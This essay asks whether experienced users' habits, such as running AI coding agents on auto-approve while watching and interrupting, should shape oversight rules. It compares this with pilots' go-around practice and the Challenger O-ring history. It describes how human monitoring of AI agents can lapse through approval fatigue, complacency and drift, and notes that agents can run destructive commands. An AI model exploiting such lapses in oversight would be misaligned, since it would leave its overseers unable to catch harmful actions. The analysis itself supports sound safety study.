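# Inferring what oversight should be from how experienced users behave

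## From what experienced users do to what oversight should be

Long-time users of a risky tool supervise it differently from beginners. They skip some of the checks that the instructions ask for and watch for things the instructions leave out. Companies, researchers and regulators sometimes treat these habits as evidence of what supervision should be. They reason that if the people who know a tool best have stopped doing something, perhaps no rule should require it. Courts reason similarly when they accept custom, the usual practice of a trade or profession, as evidence of reasonable care. But long use can dull attention as well as sharpen judgement, and an observer may not be able to tell which has happened. The debate is about how *expert practice* relates to *procedure*. Expert practice is what people with long experience of a task or tool usually do, whatever the rules say. A procedure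 is a stated rule for how to do or supervise a task safely.

A recent example with good numbers is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic, an AI company, analysed millions of interactions with its models, many of them in Claude Code, its coding agent. The study uses "agent" to mean an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as working in a loop. It plans a step, takes it, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs something from the person. To fix a bug, a coding agent might read files, edit them, install software and run tests on the programmer's machine. Some of those steps can do harm that never shows up in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval*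 (2026) that a command can delete data. Reading the wrong file can also expose secrets.

Claude Code originally showed an approval prompt, a request for a person's permission, before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a side effect called approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users who tire of the prompts can switch to auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without them.

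To see who uses full auto-approve, Anthropic grouped everyone who signed up after 19 September 2025 by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it about 20% of the time. That share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, so the increase in auto-approve may not mean that people were giving up on supervision. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent on 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced users on around 9%.

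Anthropic interprets the two curves as a change in how users oversee the system. Beginners vet each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the system run, watch it, and step in when something looks wrong. On this basis, the company advised policymakers that it was too early to mandate any particular pattern of interaction. It specifically advised against requiring humans to approve every action, which it said would add friction without necessarily adding safety. It recommended that rules focus instead on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively.

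### How much the two curves can bear

What experienced users do depends partly on how the product is set up. One of Anthropic's own caveats, most of which are in a footnote, is that Claude Code asked for approval unless the user changed a setting, so some of the rise may come from people configuring the product the way they had wanted it all along. The default has since changed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), since 14 August new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in a mode where an automated check reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. Someone who signs up today therefore skips most prompts from the first session, while last year's users often took hundreds of sessions to reach that point.

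Another possible cause is that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Interruptions would then rise even if nobody watched more closely. Software is also unusually easy to supervise, because a programmer can test, compare and review the output before releasing it. Anthropic expects the shift to come more slowly or take a different form where checking the work takes the same expertise as doing it.

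The company's reading relies mostly on the interruption rate to distinguish active monitoring from not watching. This evidence is weaker than it first appears. A user who approves each step can correct the agent by refusing at the prompt. Once the prompts are off, the user can only correct it by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even as total corrections fall. The study doesn't report refusals at the prompt by experience, so it is unclear whether total corrections rose or fell.

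The reasons people interrupt also matter. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Less often, users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. The published list doesn't include stopping a dangerous action, but it is not exhaustive, and some corrections may have prevented harm. When Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, 57% reported that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their main reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way (65%); 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. So people do interrupt for safety, but a rise in total interruptions could come entirely from users trying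 to get the work right.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, notes that even experienced users don't interrupt more than 90% of turns. That could be fine, since most turns are short and most actions harmless, but it could also mean that nobody was watching. An uninterrupted turn looks the same in the logs whether or not the user read it.

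Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. The company counts this as progress, with more autonomy, better results and less need to step in. Yet more frequent interruptions by experienced users are also treated as a good sign. Both readings may be right, since one series follows users as they gain experience and the other follows a staff and a product over time. But if a rise and a fall can both be read as good signs, the interruption rate is a weak measure of safety. The study also has no direct measure, since it does not compare how much harm experienced users and beginners suffered.

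### The inference in premises

Let X stand for running an agent on auto-approve while monitoring and interrupting. The argument from habit to rule then goes:

1. Experienced users do X.
2. They do X because of what they learned from using the tool.
3. What they learned tracks safety: had X been dangerous, they would have learned something else.
4. So oversight should be X.

Anthropic never lays the argument out like this, and its advice is more careful than line 4. But the curves can inform policy as evidence of what users know only if something like premises 2 and 3 is true, and the curves mostly support premise 1.

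There is some support for premise 2. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Some of the interviewees became more willing to grant permissions as they gained experience with a particular agent, and 57% of those who answered the survey's permission questions were more likely to grant permissions to a tool or vendor they trusted from experience or reputation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also links users' competence to the latitude they give agents. In sessions where the user seemed expert at the task, each instruction led to about 12 actions by the agent, against five for novices. Sessions rated intermediate or better reached verified success 28–33% of the time, against 15% for novice sessions. However, expertise here means knowledge of the task, not time spent with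 the tool, and success means that the person got what they set out to get, even if the agent took considerable risks that went unnoticed.

Three rival explanations fit the same auto-approve curve, and they break the argument at different points.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant. Checking less is not always complacent; it is correct if a machine almost never fails and its failures do little harm. The objection is that users have reduced their checking more than the evidence justifies because their attention has drifted. This denies premise 2, since users would not have changed because of anything they learned. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, traces complacency to competition for attention when people have several tasks at once, and finds it in experts as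 well as novices. Simple practice does not cure it, which weakens the case for treating long practice as a credential. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said that they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. Complacency can also undercut premise 1 if users who seem to be monitoring have a terminal window open but don't read it.

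Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group comes to treat a departure from its safety standard as normal because nothing bad has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. Under this account, premise 2 holds but premise 3 fails. People did learn from experience, but they learned that they had got away with it so far. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, call this false assurance from prior success and describe it as logically invalid but compelling to organisations. Johann Rehberger, quoted in Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), sees the same thing in companies that deploy AI agents, which lower their guard or drop human oversight altogether because "it worked last time." The concept applies to groups with a shared standard, so it fits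 a development team better than a lone hobbyist, though a hobbyist can draw the same faulty lesson.

A selection effect is a pattern produced by who is in the sample. If people who dislike prompts or don't mind risk are also the ones who go on to run 750 sessions, while someone who loses a week's work to a bad command quits early and drops out of the data, the curve would rise even if no one changed. Selection is therefore incompatible with premise 2 for a different reason than complacency is. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy people granted, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. That suggests that temperament or circumstances may matter a lot, although the developers also differed in experience, so learning could account for part of the gap. An earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers,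 which they cite, is consistent with both learning and selection, since people accepted more autonomy if they had more AI experience and also if they had more tolerance for risk.

Some users also turn on auto-approve out of annoyance. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), they knowingly accept the risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts in a session. They have correctly learned how burdensome the prompts are, but that is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is, so premise 3 fails here as well.

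These explanations don't exclude each other. A single user could have learned which commands are harmless, stopped reading the rest, and been fairly relaxed about risk to begin with.

### Three conclusions of rising strength

"Oversight should be X" can mean several things, and they need different amounts of evidence.

The weakest is *do not forbid X*. A regulator who accepts it lets people turn off approval prompts for every action, but may still require other safeguards. Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026), a law firm's digest, recommends human approval for agents' higher-risk actions, along with logging and continuous monitoring. Those recommendations are compatible with letting users skip the prompts for routine work.

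*Do not require more than X* rules out such additions. It implies that watching and interrupting is enough by itself, which is true only if the practice is safe, not merely no worse than clicking through prompts. Anthropic does not go that far in its August announcement, which still recommends that people themselves review an agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

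*Require X* is stronger still, because it turns a habit of experienced users into a duty for everyone, including beginners who haven't learned what experienced users supposedly have. Requiring only that a person *can* interrupt is weaker and has wider support. The companion report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents, with human oversight as a separate principle.

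Anthropic's advice against mandatory approval of every action is an instance of the weakest conclusion, which can also be supported without premises 2 and 3. If people stop reading prompts, a law that forces them to keep clicking adds little safety, whatever experienced users know. Evidence of complacency therefore strengthens the case against mandatory approval, even though it weakens the case for trusting expert practice. The company's August 2026 experiment, in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts, also supports the case against mandatory approval. None of this shows that monitoring works, because someone who has stopped reading prompts may well have stopped watching the output too.

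### Three positions

On one view, what experienced users do is the best guide to what oversight should be. People who work with a tool every day know things about it that no rule-writer does, so when their habits differ from the rule, the rule is probably out of date. Anthropic's February advice tends toward this view, with caveats.

The opposing view is that procedure must be kept separate from practice. Barkett and colleagues argue that in a young technology with no mature standard, industry practice becomes the baseline. If the baseline moves whenever habits move, nobody can use it to measure how far those habits have drifted. They want organisations to treat earlier successful deployments as precedent, not proof, and to produce fresh safety evidence for each more capable generation of systems.

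A third position treats practice as evidence of what oversight should be, but only under stated conditions. Salerno and colleagues move toward this position by advising designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because a user may click out of judgement or mere fatigue, and designers need evidence beyond the click to tell which. Roughly, the record has to be long enough for the feared failure to have appeared, and the users should be the ones who suffer the consequences of the failures they risk. Users who look less often have to be doing so out of skill and not lost attention, and the people still using the tool have to be a fair sample of those who tried it. Finally, someone should have checked the practice against outcomes or planted hazards, instead of inferring its safety from its popularity. The later sections discuss these conditions one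 by one, after the arguments for the first two positions.

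## The case for taking procedure from practice

Rule-writers can only roughly foresee the situations their rules will cover. An organisation that simply punishes skilled people for departing from a rule won't find out whether the rule fits the work.

### Who counts as the expert

Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research on workplace safety rules and found two models behind it. In the first, experts write rules as fixed, comprehensive limits on what workers may choose, and management imposes them from above and treats violations as bad behaviour to suppress. In the second, rules are "dynamic, local, situated constructions of operators as experts", and competence is largely the ability to adapt them to varied conditions. Hale and Borys propose a cycle of rule management that draws on both models.

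Sidney Dekker, a human-factors researcher, argues for something close to the operators' model. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003), he describes procedures as resources for action that cannot specify how they should be applied. He points to naval aircraft carriers, whose crews learned to handle heavier and more capable aircraft at sea with almost nothing in writing. He quotes an earlier study's description of "the ship in operation" as "the only reliable manual". Carriers still have a remarkable safety record.

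He also objects to a common argument for strict compliance, which is that investigators often find that someone broke a procedure before an accident. People may break procedures just as often when no accident follows, and a study that looks only at accidents can't show whether they do. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show that the violations are harmless. That would require comparing how often things go wrong with and without them.

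Dekker calls the worker's predicament a double bind. Workers who stick to a procedure when conditions call for something else may cause an accident and be blamed for inflexibility, while those who adapt it without knowing enough may also cause one and be blamed for breaking the rules.

One of his cases is the airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. The crew noticed a burning smell and then smoke. The co-pilot, who was flying, preferred a rapid descent and suggested dumping fuel early to make the aircraft light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on going through the smoke and fire checklists, and put off deciding about the fuel. The fire grew until the aircraft became uncontrollable, and all 229 people on board died.

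Neither pilot knew how bad the fire was or whether they could land without dumping fuel, though the co-pilot looks right in hindsight. Canada's Transportation Safety Board concluded in its 2003 report that even an immediate descent would not have got the aircraft down in time. The crash therefore illustrates how hard it is to choose between following procedure and adapting, but it doesn't show that adapting would have saved anyone.

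Dekker thinks stricter enforcement of procedures may make things worse, because people under pressure to comply wait for more evidence before they adapt, and in an emergency they may not have time. He wants organisations to find out why practice differs from procedure and to train people in when and how to adapt. This is a weaker proposal than turning practice into procedure, since he expects some adaptations to fail.

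### Work as imagined and work as done

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes "work as imagined" (how planners and managers picture a job) from "work as done" (how people carry it out). The idea is older than his terms. The opening chapter of Le Coze and Journé's *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety* links it to the French ergonomists' distinction between "prescribed work" and "real work".

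In aircraft maintenance, for example, the planner imagines a mechanic with the right parts, the right tools and enough time. The real mechanic may have half an hour before the next flight, with the aircraft parked far from base and a part missing. Dekker describes how supervisors then take a sign-off to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, while the mechanic takes it to mean that the job got done despite these obstacles.

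Work-to-rule protests show the gap between written procedure and normal practice. Staff do exactly what the rules require and no more, and work slows down or stops. Rule-writers often have the worst case in mind, so each rule adds some time or caution that is unnecessary on most days, and following all the rules can take more time than there is in a day. Hundreds of approval prompts in a session can have the same effect.

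Hollnagel further concludes that work usually goes well because of the small adjustments people make all day, and that organisations should therefore study ordinary success as well as accidents. Work-to-rule protests partly support him, because they show that nobody can follow all the rules and still finish the job. They don't show that the steps people skip are the ones that don't matter for safety.

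### Skill that people can't put into words

Sometimes the people doing the work know more than they can say. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about decisions they had made under time pressure. The commanders had usually considered only one option, though the researchers expected them to have compared at least two. They recognised a familiar type of situation, thought of an action that suited it, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they saw no problem.

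Klein's best-known example, in *Sources of Power* (1998), is a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like a small kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond as it should have. The lieutenant felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in the basement, which he hadn't known existed. He put his decision down to extrasensory perception. Klein questioned him and found a more ordinary explanation, which was that the living room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire.

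A rule-writer who had asked this lieutenant for his method would have learned nothing useful, which is a reason to watch what experts do as well as ask them. But a rule drawn from watching him, such as "Leave when the room feels wrong", wouldn't help a recruit who doesn't yet have the feeling. Unspoken skill is so a better reason to give experts some freedom than to make everyone copy them. Klein's evidence also consists of stories told afterwards, and commanders may be less likely to remember hunches that came to nothing. Klein later agreed with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that people should trust intuition only where the surroundings are regular enough to learn from and the person has had the chance to learn.

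### What must have selected the practice

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about whole traditions. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) and later books, he held that customs can carry knowledge that no single person has. In his account, groups with better rules do well, and other groups copy them or lose ground, so a practice can be right even if nobody can explain why.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter cassava, a root crop that releases cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a woman who dropped the other steps would save a lot of work and notice nothing wrong, but the remaining cyanide could poison her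 family over years. Portuguese traders took cassava to West Africa without the processing methods, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in parts of the continent.

The cassava example is hard to use in defense of shortcuts. The tradition is the long procedure, and the harm comes from the woman who trusts her own experience and only boils her cassava. A programmer who stops reading approval prompts after a few months without problems looks more like her than like the people who follow the tradition.

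The argument from tradition works only if the dangerous versions of the practice have been eliminated. People must have tried different versions, and those who used worse ones must have suffered enough that they stopped or others stopped copying them. If the harm is rare or slow, this takes a very long time or very many people. Conditions must also have stayed roughly the same since, and safety must have counted for more than the other reasons a habit spreads, such as saving time.

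In many workplaces, time probably counts for more. Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, interviewed 12 of the 55 people in a Dutch air force squadron and found 22 informal routines that staff used to get around conflicts between goals. The researchers judged that 19 of the routines improved productivity, four made the work safer and four made it slightly riskier. Twelve broke some rule or guideline, and the researchers found evidence that anyone had tested for new risks in only one case. The routines had survived mainly because they helped staff get their work done, though they don't look reckless.

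### Airline go-arounds

Airline pilots are an unusually good test of this position because they break one safety rule on a very large scale and researchers have studied why. An aircraft nearing the runway should be on the right path, at the right speed and rate of descent, with its flaps and landing gear set. Airlines commonly require this by a certain height, often 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. If the aircraft doesn't meet these conditions by then, the approach is unstable and the crew is supposed to go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away to try again.

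Pilots almost never abandon an unstable approach. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) put unstable approaches at 3.5–4% of all approaches and found that crews continued 95–97% of the unstable ones to a landing. The 2,340 pilots who answered the project's survey had a median of 10,000 flying hours, so inexperience can't explain the figure.

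Pilots have a straightforward defence for departing from procedure. In Aviation Week's *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches, Part 2*, a pilot writes that "most of us pilots do not view our current stabilized approach criteria as credible." In Code7700's *Stabilized Approach*, a pilot admits landing after finishing a turn too low. He knew he would be completely stable at 400 feet, only 100 feet below his company's limit.

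The survey gives this defence some support. Blajev and Curtis asked pilots where they would set the limits by their own judgement, partly to see whether such beliefs "could be or should be incorporated into policy guidance". The pilots thought they should be on the right path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct speed and rate of descent until about 500 feet. A single breach is enough to require a go-around, but many airlines' monitoring programmes report a flight only when it breaches more than one limit, so managers weren't asking to hear about the mildest cases either.

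Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Requiring a go-around whenever an approach is slightly fast could therefore add risk.

The project proposed three checks in place of the old rule:

| Height above ground | What the crew should have achieved | If they haven't |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | Flaps and landing gear selected for landing | Continue if they can be fully stable by 500 ft |
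| 500 ft | Fully stable | Continue if they can be stable by 300 ft |
| 300 ft and below | Still fully stable | Go around without hesitation |

The 300-foot limit comes from a calculation, not from what crews were doing. Blajev and Curtis considered the extreme case of an aircraft sinking at 1,500 feet per minute, about twice the normal rate, with its engines idling. They used the eight seconds assumed in certification rules for the engines to deliver enough power to climb. If the descent doesn't slow in that time, the aircraft loses 1,500 ÷ 60 × 8 = 200 feet. A crew that decides at 300 feet therefore has 100 feet to spare.

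The proposal takes only part of its case from practice. Crews were landing from nearly every unstable approach, which gave the project a reason to ask whether the existing limit was in the right place. The new limit came from engineering, and the scheme would forbid landing from an approach that is unstable below 300 feet. Reviewers still wanted a trial in normal operations before the Foundation adopted the scheme.

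Simulator tests later supported a limit at about that height. *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, by Campbell, Zaal and colleagues, describes tests in which airline pilots had to land from unstable positions, with no option of going around. Touchdowns from 500 and 300 feet differed little, but those from 100 feet were clearly worse. The paper recommends 300 feet as the decision point but urges caution, because simulator crews have no passengers or schedule to worry about.

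The pilots were less enthusiastic. Of the 24 who tried the new criteria, 14 found them acceptable and half wanted to change the 300-foot limit. In the first experiment, 34 of the 36 pilots had said they were satisfied with their airline's existing criteria, which doesn't fit well with the claim that pilots find those criteria unrealistic.

Air Canada has since introduced a similar scheme with a 200-foot limit and reported a 74% fall in unstable approaches continued to landing. Some of that fall could come from the new definition, because an approach that becomes stable between 500 and 200 feet may no longer count as a violation.

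### Or had the crews drifted?

Blajev and Curtis also found evidence for a less flattering explanation, which they call "normalization of deviance". Pilots who had both continued an unstable approach and gone around in the previous five years were randomly assigned to recall one or the other. Those who recalled continuing agreed much more strongly that they shouldn't have made that decision, scoring 4.15 on a six-point scale against 1.43 for those who recalled a go-around. They also reported more pressure from colleagues to land. Blajev and Curtis suspect that calling the criteria unrealistic is partly a rationalisation.

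The pilots who continued unstable approaches were also no more experienced than those who went around. Pilots who had only continued averaged 8,557 flying hours, and 46% of them were captains. Those who had only gone around averaged 9,005 hours, and 64% were captains. If landing from an unstable approach were a skill that comes with time, one would expect the pilots who continued to be the more experienced group.

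Other survey answers suggest that pilots were exercising judgement. The approaches they continued were more often in clear weather, and less often involved wind shear (sudden changes in the wind) or a wet or icy runway. Blajev and Curtis treat the low sense of risk among pilots who continued as a failure of awareness. But in some cases the risk may really have been low. The survey can't settle this because it didn't grade the approaches by how dangerous they were.

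Britain's aviation regulator sees much less room for judgement. The UK CAA's August safety notice, *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), reports that landing from an unstable approach is becoming more common. It calls the practice "insidious" because crews can mistake an uneventful landing for proof that they had enough margin. The notice does let a captain continue if a specific hazard makes going around riskier than landing. It also warns that a lower limit in clear weather may produce more rushed approaches, an objection to part of the thinking behind the 2017 proposal. *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), a trade-press column in AIN, goes further and attributes most landings from unstable approaches to deliberate non-compliance, poor teamwork or poor leadership by the captain.

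The regulator's main figure is that continuing an unstable approach makes a later adverse event, usually a hard or deep landing or a tail strike, 80–100 times more likely. Studies that look only at accidents lack this kind of comparison, and the figure makes it hard to believe that the habit as a whole is harmless. But it doesn't show where the limit should be, because the notice doesn't separate approaches that became stable at 400 feet from those that never did, or compare continuing with going around from the same position.

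According to the 2017 report, a couple of airlines told the project that their pilots complied with the go-around policy nearly 100% of the time. If that is accurate, it counts against the crews, because it shows that they can follow even the old rule in daily service. The low compliance elsewhere may then be due as much to what airlines tolerate as to what flying requires.

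## The case for setting procedure apart from practice

An organisation that tolerates departures from its limits may eventually move the limits to match. Nobody is breaking a rule at that point, but the limits no longer show how far practice has drifted. People who want to keep procedure separate from practice worry most about this, and their main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*.

### The O-ring record

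The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint kept the hot gas in, with the second as a backup for the first. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed them. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), neither organisation expected hot gas to touch the rings, because a layer of putty protected them.

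The first sign of trouble came in a 1977 pressure test, when the joints opened slightly. Thiokol had calculated that they would close tighter when a booster fired. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged would be "unacceptable". Thiokol thought the movement was harmless, and the design stayed. In late 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and stopped classifying it as a backup. NASA then waived its own requirement for a backup. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

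On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into the first ring of one joint. Nobody reported this to the top-level review before the next flight.

The tenth flight, in February 1984, damaged two joints, one between segments and one at the nozzle. This time Thiokol calculated that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held pressure. Marshall concluded in its problem report that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches", although the margin was only 0.005 inches, or about 5%. NASA approved the next flight, accepting that some erosion might occur. Erosion did occur, and the shuttle landed safely.

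Part of the increase in damage came from a safety check. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they sealed. The putty could hide a bad ring, so NASA and Thiokol raised the pressure. The higher pressure left holes in the putty, which focused hot gas on the rings in flight. At the nozzle joints, the share of flights with problems rose from 12% to 56% after one increase in pressure and to 88% after another. Witnesses from both organisations told the Commission they had known about the link.

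In January 1985 the shuttle launched with its booster O-rings at 53°F, colder than on any earlier flight. Soot got past the first ring in two of the joints between booster segments, and for the first time heat reached a second ring. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way, but still judged the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". The one-page version of Marshall's 18-page briefing used for the top-level review didn't mention temperature.

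That April the first ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and never sealed. The second ring burned too, but it held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying until someone resolved the problem or showed why it wouldn't recur. He then waived it for every flight. Marshall and Thiokol had concluded that a weak leak check had missed a bad ring and that a stronger check would prevent a repeat. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later suggested to Mulloy that the failed prediction should have made him doubt the similar analysis for the joints between segments. He replied that those joints already had the stronger check.

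In July Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned in a memo that the same failure in a joint between segments would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". In August Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying.

On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching *Challenger* below 53°F. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the original advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. The shuttle launched the next morning with its joints at 31°F. A joint in the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

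### Experts who followed their process

*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) reports that Diane Vaughan wanted to study an organisation that had broken rules, and NASA seemed to fit. But in the archives she found that NASA had a clear structure for making decisions and consistently followed it.

Vaughan's 1998 article *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, which summarises her book on the disaster, describes a repeated sequence. The booster engineers found damage and treated it as an increased risk. They analysed it, found what looked like a local cause, and redefined the damage as normal and acceptable. They then applied this wider definition of acceptable damage to the next flight.

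She gives three reasons why this went on for so long. The first is that each incident seemed to the engineers to be a separate problem, because they expected some damage from a new, reusable design and most early flights had none. The second is what she calls the culture of production. NASA had promised Congress frequent, economical flights, and a long halt for tests would have been costly. Following every rule also reassured the engineers that their assessments were right. The third is structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work hides problems from outsiders. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and reviewers could only challenge what the booster team showed them.

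Vaughan concludes that nobody broke a rule in deciding to launch. The Commission disagrees on at least one point, since it found that Marshall didn't report launch constraints to the next level of management, although NASA required it to. But NASA did hold its reviews before each flight, and engineers brought measurements and calculations to them.

This makes *Challenger* more worrying than a case of cheating. NASA had a procedure, but part of it was to check whether new damage fell within past experience, so the standard changed with the practice. A rule for supervising any risky tool would have the same weakness if its limits were based on what experienced users had so far done without an accident.

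It is less clear that NASA's practice was expert. Ray had objected since 1977, and by 1985 some of Thiokol's own engineers were alarmed. The organisation went on launching after overruling some of its best-informed people. Someone who studied only the launches, as a researcher might study only users' logs, would have missed the disagreement.

### Why margins shrink

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, call the process fine-tuning. Repeated success makes decision-makers more confident of succeeding again, and they get used to conditions that once worried them. Engineers and managers also have partly conflicting goals. After a safe flight, an engineer may conclude that the margin was big enough, while a manager may conclude that it was bigger than necessary. Both keep adjusting the system as they try to learn from experience. Starbuck and Milliken argue that these adjustments lower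 the odds of success and continue until something serious fails.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offers a more general model in which work moves around in a space with three boundaries: business failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from business failure. Workers look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from unacceptable workload. Both pressures push work toward the safety boundary.

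People notice cost and effort every day, but they often can't see the safety boundary. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence, so nothing visible happens when one person skips a check. The danger depends on which other defences other people have neglected. One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Those responsible for its design, cargo, passenger numbers, schedule and docking had each made decisions to suit their own part of the operation and could not easily see how the decisions combined. An experienced worker can therefore mistake skipping a check for a safe practice because it has never caused harm.

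Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, describes a related problem in the military, "practical drift", in which local practice gradually diverges from written procedure. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. Over nearly three years, each unit had adapted the rules to its own work. The helicopters routinely entered the no-fly zone before fighters had swept it. They also used a different radio frequency from the fighters, and an identification code meant for outside the zone. These habits caused little trouble until the units met, when they became deadly because each unit assumed that the others were following the original rules.

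If these accounts are right, people can be skilled, honest and careful and still be a poor source of safety limits. They know how the work goes when nothing fails, but they may not know how close it came to failing. Limits then need to come from something else, such as a calculation or a test to the point of failure. Someone who doesn't benefit from shortcuts should then decide when to change them.

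This doesn't mean that people should simply obey the existing rules. Like Hollnagel, Rasmussen holds that work rarely matches the written rules exactly. He also expects people to use up any extra margin that designers give them, and safety campaigns to work only while the pressure continues. He recommends finding the boundary, making it visible to workers, and letting them learn to cope near it. The proposed 300-foot limit for go-arounds, which came from a calculation, fits this advice well.

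### Is "deviance" a verdict after the fact?

Critics can object that investigators call something deviance only once they know how it ended. Rasmussen himself, like Dekker, warns against reading much into the broken rules that investigators find after an accident. Vaughan says that NASA's engineers and managers saw their decisions as normal at the time and as deviant only afterwards. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers had failed to prevent "a predictable accident". But by January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without an accident.

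The temperature evidence shows how much hindsight can help. The night before the Challenger launch, managers compared the temperatures of flights that had suffered O-ring damage and saw no pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Vaughan considers this conclusive. But those counts cover only the joints between segments. With the nozzle joints included, the Commission's list shows damage or signs of heat on ten of the 20 warmer flights. The investigators knew which kind of joint had failed, so they knew which joints to count. The engineers had less information, though Thiokol had already identified the joints between segments as the greater risk.

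Critics also point out that many organisations trim their safety margins and never have a disaster. In March 1984 George Morefield, an engineer at another contractor, told Mulloy that the Titan rocket's boosters had a similar history. Hot gas routinely reached their O-rings through a single path in the putty, and more than a thousand joints had flown without a failure. Morefield thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail, but the comparison gave NASA a real reason for confidence. *On the Edge*, a study that draws on nuclear power, describes operating near the edge of acceptable performance as increasingly common in banks, hospitals and universities too. If most organisations trim their margins and few have disasters, trimming by itself is a poor predictor of disaster.

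The best reply to the charge of hindsight is that the evidence predates the accident. Vaughan worked from more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, many of them written as the decisions were being made, so she didn't have to rely on people's later memories. The original expectation of no damage was also on record. When a member of the Commission suggested to Mulloy that NASA had loosened its criteria for flying as the damage grew, Mulloy agreed, at least for the case in which the first ring had failed to seal. Without hindsight, people can still see that a limit has moved, though they may not be able to tell whether the move was dangerous.

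The point about organisations that trim without disaster is harder to answer. Defenders can say that drift only raises the odds of an accident, so plenty of organisations will drift and be lucky. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If fine-tuning continues until a serious failure, any organisation that hasn't had one may not have reached it yet. Vaughan also chose her case because of the disaster, so it can't show how often the same process ends harmlessly.

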